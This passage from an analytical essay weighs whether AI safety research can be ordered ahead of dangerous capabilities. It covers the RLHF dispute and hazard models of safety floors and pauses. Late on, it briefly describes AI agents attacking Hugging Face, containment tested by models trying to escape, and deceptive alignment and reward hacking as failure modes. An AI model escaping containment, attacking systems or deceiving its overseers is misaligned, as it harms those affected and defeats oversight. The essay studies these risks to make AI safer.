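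The essay's main AI example is also weaker than it seems. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. A safety technique that comes two years late can miss several generations of models, even though two years is a short delay for most technologies. Discoveries whose dates are fixed only to within two years can still happen in many different orders.

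Drago also disputes the older history. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built wide paved roads and handcarts don't need draught animals. The Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases show that an invention can be possible for centuries without anyone making or using it. They are a poor guide to how long an AI idea would go undiscovered or unused, since ancient societies had no research industry and thousands of people now compete to find the next improvement in AI.

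Barnett and colleagues also argue that attempts to control a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed, as did American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Drago objects that nobody could refute this theory, because its supporters can always say that a technology people gave up offered no decisive advantage. This objection is only partly fair, because anyone could have predicted that governments would want nuclear bombs more than human clones.

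The bigger problem for the essay is that its examples are about stopping a technology permanently. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology. If people can delay one technology but not another, they can change the order.

People can also bring a technology forward. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with coal and oil. Sandberg adds that the price of solar modules falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so early purchases made later ones cheaper. He thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably advanced their technologies by a decade or more, but he considers them bad examples because each was part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. These cases show that states can change the order if they try hard enough,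 but they provide little evidence about whether one laboratory could.

Drago names some smaller groups that he thinks made a large difference. Google published the Transformer design, wealthy donors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although, he says, most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that general AI is now decades closer, and cites the earlier arrival dates that experts have forecast since 2020. But experts may also have changed their forecasts because they had underestimated how fast the field was already moving, so we can't use their forecasts to measure how much these decisions contributed.

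*Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a more moderate view, which fits the evidence better. Existing technologies can be combined in far more ways than anyone can try, people explore the combinations haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to attract more investment. On the other hand, the useful combinations may be few, and inventors can reach the same facts about nature by many routes. The essay concludes that choices can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to turn up eventually. If that is right, premise 2 is roughly true over a century but doubtful over the few years that matter for AI safety.

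### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a hard case because researchers developed it partly as safety work and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it helpful or polite. In RLHF, people compare several of its answers to the same request. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model until its answers get higher predicted scores. The simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers people have written. RLHF is useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. It is limited as a safety technique because the model learns to produce answers that look good, and some of those may be bad in ways the raters cannot see.

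Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose actions people can't easily evaluate, and he wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge those actions. Those methods also rely on training a model with expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. The first RLHF project succeeded in 2017, and by 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had applied the technique to language models.

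In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, Christiano defended research on RLHF against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that by the time it became important, somebody would be increasingly certain to develop it. He also expected capability gains from safety research to be a small part of all progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and adding people brings diminishing returns.

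Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

But those few days are how much earlier *powerful AI* would come, not how much earlier RLHF came. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without this work (an assumption, not Christiano's figure), safety researchers gained almost a year to study the technique's faults and build on it, while powerful AI would come only a few days sooner. In that case, one group did change the order, and for the better. So the defence doesn't require order to be irrelevant, only that the work sped up RLHF much more than it sped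 up powerful AI.

Oliver Habryka, who is also part of the AI safety community, disagreed with most of this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, and so explained most of ChatGPT's success. He also doubted that rivals would soon have used RLHF in the same way. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of its people had come from OpenAI.

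Habryka also recalled that people defending RLHF in earlier arguments had said it might well not be developed without them, so they couldn't then say it was bound to be developed anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop it eventually, and that the value was in getting it early and moving on to the next problem.

That reply is consistent, but it limits the benefit as well as the harm. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, developing it early gave both safety researchers and AI companies one extra year with the technique. The work was worth doing only if that year's benefit to safety outweighed the harm from faster AI progress and fiercer competition.

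### Days, weeks or months

Much of the disagreement was about why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano gave more credit to its design as a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon came up as a possible test, but it is weak evidence for either side because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and he judged the result too bad to be economically viable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

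Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He said that if people made such large claims about every important model, company and chip, the effects would add up to far more than the total to be explained. He later conceded that part of this objection was wrong, because the variances have to add up to the total variance, rather than the effects to the total effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for a change of $10 billion, since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$.

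The two came closer to agreeing once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment in AI. Habryka put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought this might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

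Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. Since he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, his figures imply that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

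All these figures are guesses, as both men acknowledged, because nobody can observe a 2023 without ChatGPT. Christiano's estimate of a few days and Habryka's of 16 weeks also differ partly because the first covers one researcher's work and the second covers the release of a product that many people built.

In its reply to Christiano, Conjecture disputes the assumption that others will quickly find whatever is valuable. It argues that few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about this a few years before the wider field did, and laboratories trained models to do it only after the wider field learned of it. If Conjecture has the history right, a useful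 idea that needed no extra training compute went largely unexploited for years, which is direct evidence against premise 2.

Conjecture also argues that a small early gain can have large consequences because progress is exponential at first. This is true of capability, but less so of dates. If capability grows as $C_0e^{gt}$ and an idea multiplies it by $k$, every later level arrives earlier by

$$\frac{\ln k}{g}.$$

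A head start stays the same length in time even as the gap in capability widens. A one-week head start therefore brings a dangerous system forward by one week, however fast capability is growing.

In many cases, even less of the lead survives. In the equation for compute-bound progress, with $\beta = 1$ and fivefold yearly growth, a one-year lead shrinks to about four months after one year and to about one month after two. Extra investment can offset this by speeding up later progress, and Habryka thinks ChatGPT attracted a lot of such investment.

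Conjecture points out that small effects also add up across people. If each of the hundred people who accelerated AI most brought it forward by at least four days, and the effects were additive, together they brought it forward by more than a year.

### More companies in the race

Besides the date, Habryka was most worried about the number of companies in the race. He thought ChatGPT had started a contest between Microsoft and Google, and that both were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. He also thought their heavy investment would make regulation harder to pass. Another participant suggested that regulation might instead become easier to pass, because large companies often favour rules that burden smaller competitors, and a series of disruptive products might increase public support for regulation.

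Powerful AI could arrive in the same month whether two careful companies or six hurried ones were close to building it, so an estimate in weeks leaves out that difference.

Christiano saw some benefits in an earlier rush. He argued that if people kept underestimating what language models could do, progress would be slower for a while and then more abrupt. He preferred that the training runs producing transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase later. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones.

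Conjecture rejects the argument about abrupt change. It says that bringing out the hidden abilities of existing models itself advances capabilities, and that nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe in which model. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that a later and more sudden discovery would be safer. That depends on what people would do with the extra time.

### Knowing which order is safer

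Christiano and Habryka both took the dangers of AI seriously and knew RLHF well, but they disagreed about whether developing it early did more good than harm. Anyone who wants to improve the order of discoveries has to answer that sort of question before the discoveries are made.

One objection is that this requires guessing the sequence of bottlenecks. The effect of RLHF, for example, depended on what was holding AI companies back. If they already had capable models but could not make them behave well enough to sell, RLHF removed an important obstacle and investment followed. If the models were not yet capable enough, RLHF made little difference. Habryka had argued for about two years that RLHF addressed a commercial bottleneck. As he remembers it, Christiano thought this unlikely, because otherwise more capability researchers would have been working on RLHF.

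Once the current bottleneck is gone, something else becomes scarce, and the value of the next discovery depends on what that is. A researcher choosing a safety project today may need to know whether chips, data, ideas or customers will be in short supply in three years, as well as what the bottleneck is now. Christiano himself expected his next techniques to work in much smaller models than they turned out to need.

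People disagree about which technologies count as protective even when they know what the technologies do, so better forecasts of dates would not settle Nielsen's doubt about this. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack lets a country destroy another, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments influence over people's minds. Vaccines save lives, but a state could also develop them to protect its own side in a biological war. Nielsen finds that people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, but some call the technology obviously defensive and others call it obviously offensive.

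Dual-use techniques such as RLHF have the same ambiguity, and Nielsen has argued that some safety and alignment research has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

Still, Sandbrink and colleagues think foresight is sometimes possible, and Sandberg describes when it is easier. It helps if the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, if the technology improves in small steps, or if it spreads slowly enough for people to observe what it does. People could predict that nuclear weapons would be destructive long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. By contrast, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no use for it, and American engineers drew on it for the stealth bomber.

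Sandberg thinks deliberate reordering works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and has few indirect effects. New encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers are a good example. Researchers know that a powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and the new methods address that weakness. RLHF fits these conditions badly. Its direct effect on a model's answers was fairly predictable, but the dispute is mostly about its indirect effects on customers, investors and rival companies. Sandberg expects general-purpose technologies to be especially hard to judge, and AI is one of them. A test for one dangerous behaviour should be easier to assess than a new training method, although a company might release a model sooner because it passed the test.

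Reordering also requires someone who can speed up the protective technology. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the technology is understudied or simple, or when people can build on something that already works, and he considers it a good sign if the work is unglamorous. One funder who sees the value of a neglected technique can pay for it even if others disagree. Acting alone is dangerous with dual-use research, though. Conjecture points out that any group can decide on its own that advancing capabilities will help alignment, so more groups are likely to advance them than would be ideal.

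Nielsen would address the uncertainty by having independent people from different backgrounds regularly judge whether a line of work reduces risk. He is also tempted by a just-in-time approach, which would give up long-range forecasts and respond to problems that are imminent or well understood. This would avoid many bad guesses about order, but it works only if protections can be developed within the warning time. If a capability is six months away, a safety technique that needs fifteen months of research will be nine months late.

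## Why two routes to the same capability can carry different risk

Suppose three discoveries arrive in months 6, 12 and 18. One lets AI systems attack well-defended computer networks, one is a defence that stops those attacks, and one is unrelated. By month 18 all three exist, whatever their order. Until then, the networks are exposed whenever the attack exists and the defence doesn't.

| Order of arrival | Months exposed | Chance of a catastrophe |
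|---|---|---|
| Defence, attack, unrelated | 0 | 0% |
| Defence, unrelated, attack | 0 | 0% |
| Unrelated, defence, attack | 0 | 0% |
| Attack, defence, unrelated | 6 | 5.8% |
| Unrelated, attack, defence | 6 | 5.8% |
| Attack, unrelated, defence | 12 | 11.3% |

The last column assumes a hazard of 1 per cent a month while the networks are exposed and no hazard otherwise. Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of a catastrophe over $m$ exposed months is $1-e^{-0.01m}$.

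This is a problem for premise 3, that risk depends only on which levels of capability AI reaches and when. The attack arrives in different months in some rows, but that can't explain the difference in risk between the two orders that begin with the attack. It arrives in month 6 in both, yet swapping the defence and the unrelated advance nearly doubles the risk.

However, the example makes reordering look easy because it assumes that the defence works perfectly, that researchers can develop it before anyone has seen the attack, and that moving it earlier has no downside. It also assumes that all the danger comes from the attack capability existing, and none from developing it.

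### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays vulnerable to it, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and waiting longer before the event does not in itself increase the risk.

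The same distinction applies to each advance in AI. A model that might act against its developers' intentions creates state hazard, since every month of use gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows creates step hazard.

Let $F$ be the capability of the best AI system, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $h(F)$ be the state hazard per month at that level, and $k(F)$ the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The total hazard per month is

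$$\lambda = h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}.$$

Adding this up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. We can also add it up over capability levels instead of months:

$$H=\int_0^1 h(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF.$$

Here $dt/dF$ is the time AI spends per unit of capability at each level, and it appears only in the state term. If AI passes through the same levels at half the speed, total state hazard doubles and total step hazard stays the same. Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month at every level and the step hazards add up to 0.1. A 12-month route then has a cumulative hazard of 0.22, which means a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe. A 24-month route has a cumulative hazard of 0.34 and a 29 per cent chance. The slower route is more dangerous in this example because nobody uses the extra year to make anything safer.

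Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this reasoning to argue that faster technological development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

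The step term is independent of speed only if step hazard is proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), write that doing the same risky experiments earlier leaves cumulative risk unchanged, but that faster growth raises this risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, the same advance takes half as many months and carries twice the risk. Sudden jumps, such as those a compute overhang might cause, would then be more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level.

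The formula for $H$ depends only on which levels AI reaches and when, so it is premise 3 in mathematical form. It leaves out what people learn about safety along the way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a very rough estimate that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The risk falls because more safety research comes before the dangerous step, so it depends on the order of events.

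### Adding safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan has built a model that includes this effect. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a leading AI laboratory that divides its compute $K$ between capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research gets a share $x$, safety research gets a share $s$, and customers get the rest. Four equations describe what happens:

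$$K(t)=K_0e^{Gt}$$

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\sigma(F)\,y(s)$$

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

Compute grows at a fixed rate $G$ whatever the laboratory or its regulator does, and in Gan's numerical scenario it doubles every six months. Capability rises faster when more compute goes into capability research, but with diminishing returns. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, quadrupling that compute doubles the speed at which capability rises. The factor $\phi(F)$ accounts for AI models that help with research, and rises tenfold over the period.

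$S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. It grows by $\sigma(F)$ a month when safety research gets its usual share of compute, and $y(s)$ adjusts that rate for other shares. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the laboratory has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so raising safety research from its usual 5 per cent of compute to all of it makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

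Knowledge reduces state and step hazard in the same proportion. Each time $S$ grows by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the hazard halves.

The scenario takes its main inputs from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory at full speed gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. It takes 18 months to get from the start to the end, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Progress is slow at first, and the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in about the last three months. Gan assigns three quarters of the danger to that upper half.

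The factor $e^{-S}$ makes premise 3 fail in the model. Two laboratories can reach every capability level on the same dates and still face different risks, because one knows more about safety at each level. Gan assumes this without deriving it from evidence. But the assumption is weak, since it requires only that safety research does some good, and the model shows how large the effect could be under stated conditions.

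### Learning first and replaying development

Growing compute gives a laboratory that waits an unusual advantage. Suppose it starts developing its models $\tau$ months late. It can then follow the full-speed path with a smaller share of its compute, because

$$x_0e^{-G\tau}\,K(\tau+u)=x_0\,K(u),$$

where $x_0$ is the usual research share and $u$ is the time since development began. The left side is the research compute of the late laboratory and the right side is that of one that started on time. Since they are equal, the late laboratory passes through every capability level at the same speed, exactly $\tau$ months later. Gan calls this the replay identity. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs 12.5 per cent of its compute for capability research instead of 50 per cent.

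Gan uses this to design a policy called learn-then-replay. For twelve months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, so capability does not advance. It then replays the full-speed path with 12.5 per cent of its compute and gives the rest to safety research. Customers get nothing until development ends in month 30.

Gan tests this policy assuming that safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. The year of learning adds 1.96 to $S$, and the 18 months of development add another 2.78. Together they reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of about 114. The chance of a catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario.

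Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the 75 per cent assumes more productive safety research. If research were half as productive as in the main scenario, the full-speed risk would be 93.5 per cent, so at 69 per cent of the main scenario's productivity the risk is between 75 and 93.5 per cent. At the main scenario's productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2 per cent.

Under the policy, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If a regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as in the main scenario, a version with a smaller loss would meet the same limit on monthly hazard. That version has a learning period of 7.5 months, reduces the five-year value to customers by 4.1 per cent and leaves a risk of 8 per cent.

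Under learn-then-replay, the laboratory makes a year's worth of safety discoveries before its next capability advance. This changes the order of discoveries, but it also delays every capability by a year, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to order without knowing the effect of delay alone.

Gan considers a case in which safety research produces no knowledge. A regulator requires the laboratory to give 25 per cent of its compute to this research and most of the rest to customers, which leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18. The chance of a catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability without learning anything useful.

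A one-year pause at the start has the opposite effect, lowering the chance by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything during it. A late pause can raise the risk. Waiting at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is not very dangerous. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. This benefit depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If rushing is disproportionately dangerous, the faster progress after the pause might cancel the benefit.

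So delay can raise or lower the risk in this model even if what people know about safety stays the same. To find the effect of order, we need a policy that doesn't change when capabilities arrive.

### Changing the order without moving a capability

Gan's safety floor moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research as it was. Every capability level arrives on the same date as at full speed, but the laboratory knows more about safety when it gets there. In the main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe falls by 29.1 percentage points, from 75 to about 46 per cent. The formulas give the same result if the safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent, which makes learning about safety 1.62 times as fast.

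If safety research produces nothing, the floor leaves the risk unchanged, while slowing down can increase it. Customers would still have lost compute for no benefit.

Gan recalculates the effect of the safety floor under nine other assumptions about safety research, each with a full-speed risk of 75 per cent. The floor lowers the risk least, by 7.4 points, when research is a quarter as productive. It lowers the risk most, by 43.7 points, when safety research benefits from the growth of compute as well as from its share. If half of safety knowledge becomes obsolete over the period, the floor lowers the risk by 21.3 points.

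Another version of the model represents dual-use research by assuming that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. The floor then brings capabilities forward slightly, but risk still falls by 27.7 points, only 1.4 points less than without the spillover. The result would be less favourable if the research mainly advanced capability, or if it attracted new investors and rivals, as RLHF may have done.

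A critic could still object that the safety floor adds safety research as well as reordering it, because by month 18 the laboratory has made more safety discoveries than it would have at full speed. For a stricter test, we can use Gan's formulas to keep the capability dates and total safety knowledge fixed, and change only when the knowledge arrives.

| When the laboratory gets its safety knowledge | Chance of a catastrophe |
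|---|---|
| All of it at the start | 69% |
| Steadily over 18 months | 75% |
| All of it at the end | 99.6% |

In all three cases the laboratory ends up with the same capability and the same knowledge on the same date, but the risks differ widely. Getting the knowledge sooner lowers the risk only a little compared with learning steadily, because most of the danger comes in the last three months, when a laboratory that learns steadily already has most of its knowledge. Getting it too late greatly raises the risk. These are extreme cases that no laboratory could choose, but they show that premise 3 is false in the model even if safety research gets no extra resources.

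In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a more realistic choice. Customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and all the compute this frees goes to safety research. If the laboratory spreads that compute evenly, the safety share rises to about 15 per cent, and the model's formulas give a 58 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If it uses more of the compute early on, the chance falls to 51 per cent. The capability dates are the same in both cases.

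Not all of that seven-point difference comes from order. Early in the period, compute is scarcer and the models are less useful, so customers lose less value when the laboratory takes a given share of its compute away from them. The same loss to customers therefore lets the laboratory use a larger share of its compute for safety.

The companion paper also helps separate order from delay. Starting from the evenly spread allocation, a laboratory can take a little more compute for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research reduces the cumulative hazard by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers, because slowing capability also gives safety research more time. Most of the reduction would therefore occur without any delay. When Gan looks for the best use of the customers' 11.5 per cent, allowing cuts to capability research improves the result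 by less than one percentage point. This improvement depends on the budget, since customers also lose something from delay. Slowing capability research becomes more worthwhile with a larger budget.

### When safety research is too weak

All these benefits depend on how productive safety research is, meaning how much a month of it reduces later hazard. Nobody has measured this. Gan asks how productive it would have to be for a regulator to make two promises at once: that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling $\bar c$, and that no capability will arrive more than twelve months late. (The second is there because a rival might overtake a slower laboratory.)

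In the scenario, the hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory therefore needs enough safety knowledge to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even if it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months.

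More generally, let $a$ be productivity as a fraction of its value in the main scenario. The time $T$ needed to finish development must satisfy

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\left[h(1)/\bar c\right]}{a\,\bar\sigma\,\bar y},$$

where $h(1)$ is the final model's state hazard before any safety research, $\bar y$ is 2.74, the fastest possible rate of learning relative to the usual one, and $\bar\sigma$ is the knowledge gained in a month at the usual share. The two promises allow 30 months: 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. Since $17.2/30$ is about 0.57, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. This is true of every possible policy, and Gan notes that changing the order of research doesn't help. The laboratory has to produce the knowledge, and it can't produce it any faster.

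Gan defines the productivity bound as the lowest productivity that a regulator can't rule out. If the bound is at least 0.69, learn-then-replay meets both guarantees. If it is below 0.57, no policy does. Between the two, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

This limit means that reordering can't bring the hazard below a strict ceiling in time, but it can still lower the risk. With research a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, neither promise can be met, but the safety floor still lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 7.4 percentage points. The benefit disappears completely only when safety research has no effect on hazard, in which case premise 3 is true in the model.

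Enforcing the ceiling when research is this weak can even do harm. In Gan's simulation with research productivity at a quarter of its main value, the laboratory slows down so much to stay under the ceiling that some capabilities arrive more than four years late. The monthly hazard is lower, but it lasts for so many more months that the total chance of a catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points.

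### Judgments, not measurements

The AI Futures Project writes that it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment, and that it gives its numbers "for the sake of example". These numbers include the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk, and a risk of around 40 per cent if the government capped the danger each company may create and independent assessors checked it.

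Gan calculates the productivity of safety research by assuming that a twelve-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, causes the fall from 75 to 40 per cent. This means the total cumulative hazard has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the knowledge gained during it has to reduce the original hazard to 0.493. Each month of research must therefore remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Every result for the main scenario depends on this figure.

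The estimate that a month of research removes 8.3 per cent may well be too high. The AI Futures Project expects the cap on risk to give researchers extra time and also to encourage companies to use safer designs, pay for better monitoring and stop using models that misbehave. If part of the fall to 40 per cent comes from these changes by companies, a month of research removes less than the estimate. Gan acknowledges that treating the whole fall as the effect of a pause is a modelling choice, and that it makes safety research productive in the model. If research is half as productive, the safety floor lowers the risk by 14.9 points instead of 29.1.

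Many people would also start from a lower risk than 75 per cent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan therefore repeats the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, reducing the hazards in proportion. The table shows the remaining risk under two of the policies. The figures below the first row come from applying the same proportional reduction to the main results.

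| Full-speed risk | With the safety floor | With learn-then-replay, at 69% productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 46% | 8% |
| 25% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

When the original risk falls from 75 to 5 per cent, the absolute benefit of the safety floor shrinks from 29 percentage points to less than 3, but the share of the risk it removes rises from 39 to about 55 per cent. The companion paper shows a similar pattern, with higher early spending on safety lowering the risk from 25 to 14 per cent at the lower starting point. The productivity needed to keep both promises stays the same only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk.

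The results are more sensitive to whether early safety knowledge still protects later models. The main scenario assumes that everything the laboratory learns from its first model works equally well on the last, far more capable one. Learn-then-replay can then keep the hazard under the ceiling even if safety research is 31 per cent less productive than Gan's main estimate. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, safety research must be 7 per cent more productive than the estimate, so a regulator relying on the estimate could no longer promise that the policy would do so.

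## Whether safety techniques can arrive before the capabilities they address

In Gan's model, learning early lowers the risk because what a laboratory learns from its first system still protects its last and most capable one. Researchers can develop some real safety techniques today, but others have to wait for AI systems strong enough to try them on, and by then the dangerous capability may already exist.

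### Techniques that need a strong model

Christiano hoped to follow RLHF with two methods, debate and task decomposition. In debate, two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. In task decomposition, AI assistants help break a hard question into parts that a person can check. He expected both to start giving interesting results in models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

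If that means a hundred times as much training compute, the wait is almost three years when compute grows fivefold a year. If it means a hundred times as many parameters, the wait is longer, since larger models also need more training data.

Debate depends on model size because a judge learns something only if the debaters can follow a difficult argument and find its flaws, which a weak model can't do. Christiano had similar trouble even with RLHF. His first attempt to apply it to language models, in 2017, used the older LSTM design, and the results did not look promising enough to justify a larger version. The argument against his early work that he finds most convincing is that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well in GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and worked on approaches better suited to small models in the meantime.

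Other techniques have to wait because the problem they address doesn't exist yet. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen close to the dangerous systems because these can show interesting forms of reward hacking and deceptive alignment. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In deceptive alignment, it behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Researchers with weaker models can describe such failures, but they have to guess which remedies would work.

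Having the idea for a safety technique early doesn't make it usable sooner if it needs a model that doesn't exist yet. If that model is also the dangerous one, the technique can't be ready before the dangerous capability unless someone can study the model safely before releasing it.

A system close to the dangerous ones may come a generation before them, which gives researchers some time. How much they can do with it depends on what they have already built. Christiano defended RLHF partly because he thought it was hard to work on more advanced methods before anyone had made the basic one work.

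### What researchers can build early

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that people without access to strong AI can still help make it safer. It points out that many early internet protocols had no security built in, which has left the internet still less secure than it could have been. It also recommends preparing tools and ideas for a crisis, making datasets and benchmarks that give other researchers a concrete goal, and identifying approaches that will not work.

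Work of this kind can start early because it depends little on the details of future models. One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, software that flags unusual behaviour. It can warn an operator about misuse or an unexpected new ability and trigger an automatic shutdown. Developers would have to adapt a detector to each new model, but they can work out the method on existing ones. They can also apply general engineering principles early, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and using several layers of defence in case one fails.

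Researchers may be able to build a protection long before they can test it properly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. Models now run with restricted privileges inside virtual machines, on computers isolated from the internet by network barriers. These methods are old, so a laboratory could set them up before it trains a dangerous model. But OpenAI tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. A barrier that holds against a weak model may not hold against a stronger one, so a laboratory can get the best evidence that containment works only once it has a model with the capabilities it needs to contain.

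A safety technique that arrives early must also be cheap enough for developers to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that lowering the cost of a safety feature makes designers more likely to include it. Research that makes a known protection cheaper can therefore change the order in which protections and dangers reach the public, even without a new discovery.

### When to stop and learn

If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, a laboratory might do better to develop further before it pauses to learn. Gan derives a condition for when this is worthwhile. The laboratory follows the full-speed path until month $t$, then stops capability research for $\delta$ months and moves that compute to safety research. Afterwards it continues along the same path, $\delta$ months late. The pause reduces cumulative hazard by

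$$V(t)=\int_t^T \lambda(u)\left[1-e^{-z(u)}\right]du-w(t)\,g.$$

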